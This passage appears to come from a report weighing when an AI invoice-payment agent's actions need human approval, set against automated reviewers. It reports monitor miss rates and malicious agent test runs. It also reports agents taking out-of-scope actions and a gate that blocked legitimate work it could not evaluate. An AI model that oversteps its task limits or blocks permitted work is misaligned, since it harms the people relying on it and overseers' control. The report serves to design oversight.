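The company also needs to measure how often approvers catch harmful requests, but too few real ones reach them. With these figures, only about seven a year get past the automated reviewer to the three approvers. The company can send each approver one harmless test request a week, such as a duplicate invoice. Approving a test has no effect, as in Anthropic's experiment. An approver who caught 20 of 50 tests in a year would have an estimated catch rate of 40%, with a 95% interval from about 28% to 54%. This would show that the approver is above the 13% break-even point, provided the tests are as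 hard to spot as real mistakes.

The company should tell approvers that it tests them, and should use the results mainly to improve the prompts and the workload. If it punishes every missed test, approvers may protect themselves by refusing good payments, so it should also count wrong refusals.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore guidance described earlier, recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. These figures are easy to collect, and an approver who answers every request in two seconds is probably not reading them. But neither figure measures how many harmful requests the approver stops.

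Three similar overrides within three months should start a review of the rule, because routine exceptions in Norwegian hospitals were mostly signs of rules that didn't fit the work. If the electricity payment keeps needing an override, the company may need a fourth approver or an earlier payment date. Someone should first confirm that the overrides were justified, so that the company doesn't change the rule to allow repeated abuse.

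### Other published schemes

Most published schemes use similar criteria, but they differ on which actions reach a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sorts actions by reversibility and impact. Its gate applies "deny" rules, then "allow" rules, and sends everything else to a person. The invoice scheme puts an automated reviewer before the person, which spares the approvers almost 400 small decisions a day.

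*Think Before You Act* (2026) requires an agent to hand a decision to a person when the action is prohibited or irreversible, or when it is unclear whether the action is allowed. The last condition is sensible, and the scheme uses it for the eight small payments that the reviewer is unsure about. But if a person had to decide on every irreversible action, they would have to review every $40 courier payment that the bank can't recall. The message to the approver also contains the agent's reasoning about whether the action is allowed, which could persuade the approver to accept a mistake.

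IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to watching an agent that needs no approval. At the second level, a person approves significant steps such as payments and changes to a database. Each approver for the invoice agent would then get about 148 prompts per day. The third level requires approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. The scheme is closest to this level, and the scheme's calculation is one way to set the amount.

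*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) proposes three tiers: approve automatically, notify the user, or require approval. The thresholds can be learned from what users always approve. That would reduce prompts, but interviews by Salerno and colleagues suggest it could also lead the system to automatically approve actions that users had accepted only out of fatigue. A company could safely use approval history only if approvers were still catching test requests during the period it covers.

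*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores a whole agent on twelve dimensions, including its authority, its reach and whether its actions are reversible. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* also ranks whole agents, and measures an agent's autonomy by the number of steps it takes between human checkpoints. Such scores help a company decide whether to deploy an agent and how closely to watch it. They are less useful for daily approvals, because an invoice agent would get a high risk score even though three-quarters of its actions are only reading or drafting.

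Little evidence shows how well any of these designs works as a whole. Podala Narasimha grades autonomy by environment and risk, caps budgets and adds automatic cut-offs, but reports no measurements of attacks stopped or delays caused. Separate studies support the parts of the invoice scheme, but nobody has tested them together.

### Should automated reviewers replace people?

The case for replacing human reviewers is strong because the automated reviewer caught far more than people did in Anthropic's experiment. Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitor as an automatic gate, with no person involved. For one agent, the gate cut the share of malicious test runs that ended in harm from 43% to 5%, while completed legitimate runs fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120.

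The scheme accepts this argument for most actions. About 97% of the agent's actions go ahead or fail without a person's involvement. But the programmer Simon Willison points out that an 89% catch rate still lets through 11% of dangerous actions, and Ji and colleagues found a much higher miss rate when the limits of the task were unclear. Hossain and colleagues also found that when their gate had access to only part of the agent's activity, it blocked whatever it couldn't evaluate, and completion of legitimate tasks fell to 77%. They suggest sending such cases to a person, along with a statement of what evidence is missing.

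The right amount of human approval therefore depends on how good the reviewer is. If it missed 54% of harmful payments, as Claude Code's reviewer did with out-of-scope actions in one test, a person's approval would be worthwhile for payments from about $3,700 instead of $10,000. If it missed only 5%, the threshold would rise to $40,000. If approvers caught less than 13% of the harmful test requests, the company should drop the one-person tier and spend the money on tighter limits or phone calls to suppliers, because an approval that doesn't work would only make the process look safer.

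### Does accountability require a person's approval?

A supplier who loses money, or a shareholder whose company does, can reasonably want to know who made the decision. IMDA insists that people remain accountable for agents. Surapani and colleagues ask that every consequential action be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterward.

A company can meet all three without having a person approve every payment. A named manager owns each standing rule, so the manager who set a $10,000 limit is responsible for what happens below it. The log links each payment to the rule or approval that allowed it. A supplier whose invoice the reviewer blocks can reach a person who can reverse the decision.

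Asking people to approve everything can make accountability worse. Someone who answers 650 prompts a day will be recorded as the approver of every mistake but will have little chance of preventing one. The case for human approval is much stronger for a few large or unusual decisions, where the approver has time to understand the choice and can fairly be held accountable for it. If a law or contract requires two people to decide, the company must comply regardless of its own calculation.

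### Does the delay cost more than it saves?

Checking during a task can save time if it catches errors early. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model to determine when an agent should pause, weighing the time each check takes against the time needed to find a mistake and redo the work after it. They had 48 people each supervise agents both with these pauses and with a single check at the end. The pauses cut the average completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them.

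The result is less relevant to an agent that is usually right. The agents in the study often made mistakes, so there was a lot of rework to avoid, and the study compared an early check with a late one, not with no check. Early approval would save little time for an invoice agent that makes one mistake in 400 payments, so it would have to be justified by the losses it prevents.

Requiring approval for medium payments is worthwhile only if the delay costs little. On an average medium payment, the approver prevents $6 of expected loss and spends $1 of working time, which leaves $5 to cover delay and wrong refusals. A 2% discount for paying a $30,000 invoice early is worth $600. If waiting for approval made the company miss that discount on one payment in 120, the approvals would no longer be worthwhile.

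The agent should therefore ask for approval as soon as the invoice arrives, and the request should show the payment deadline. Most invoices allow days or weeks for payment, so waiting an hour for approval at that point does almost no harm. In work where minutes matter, such as restoring a failed server, an automated reviewer or a rule that people agreed on in advance may be better than waiting for a person to approve.
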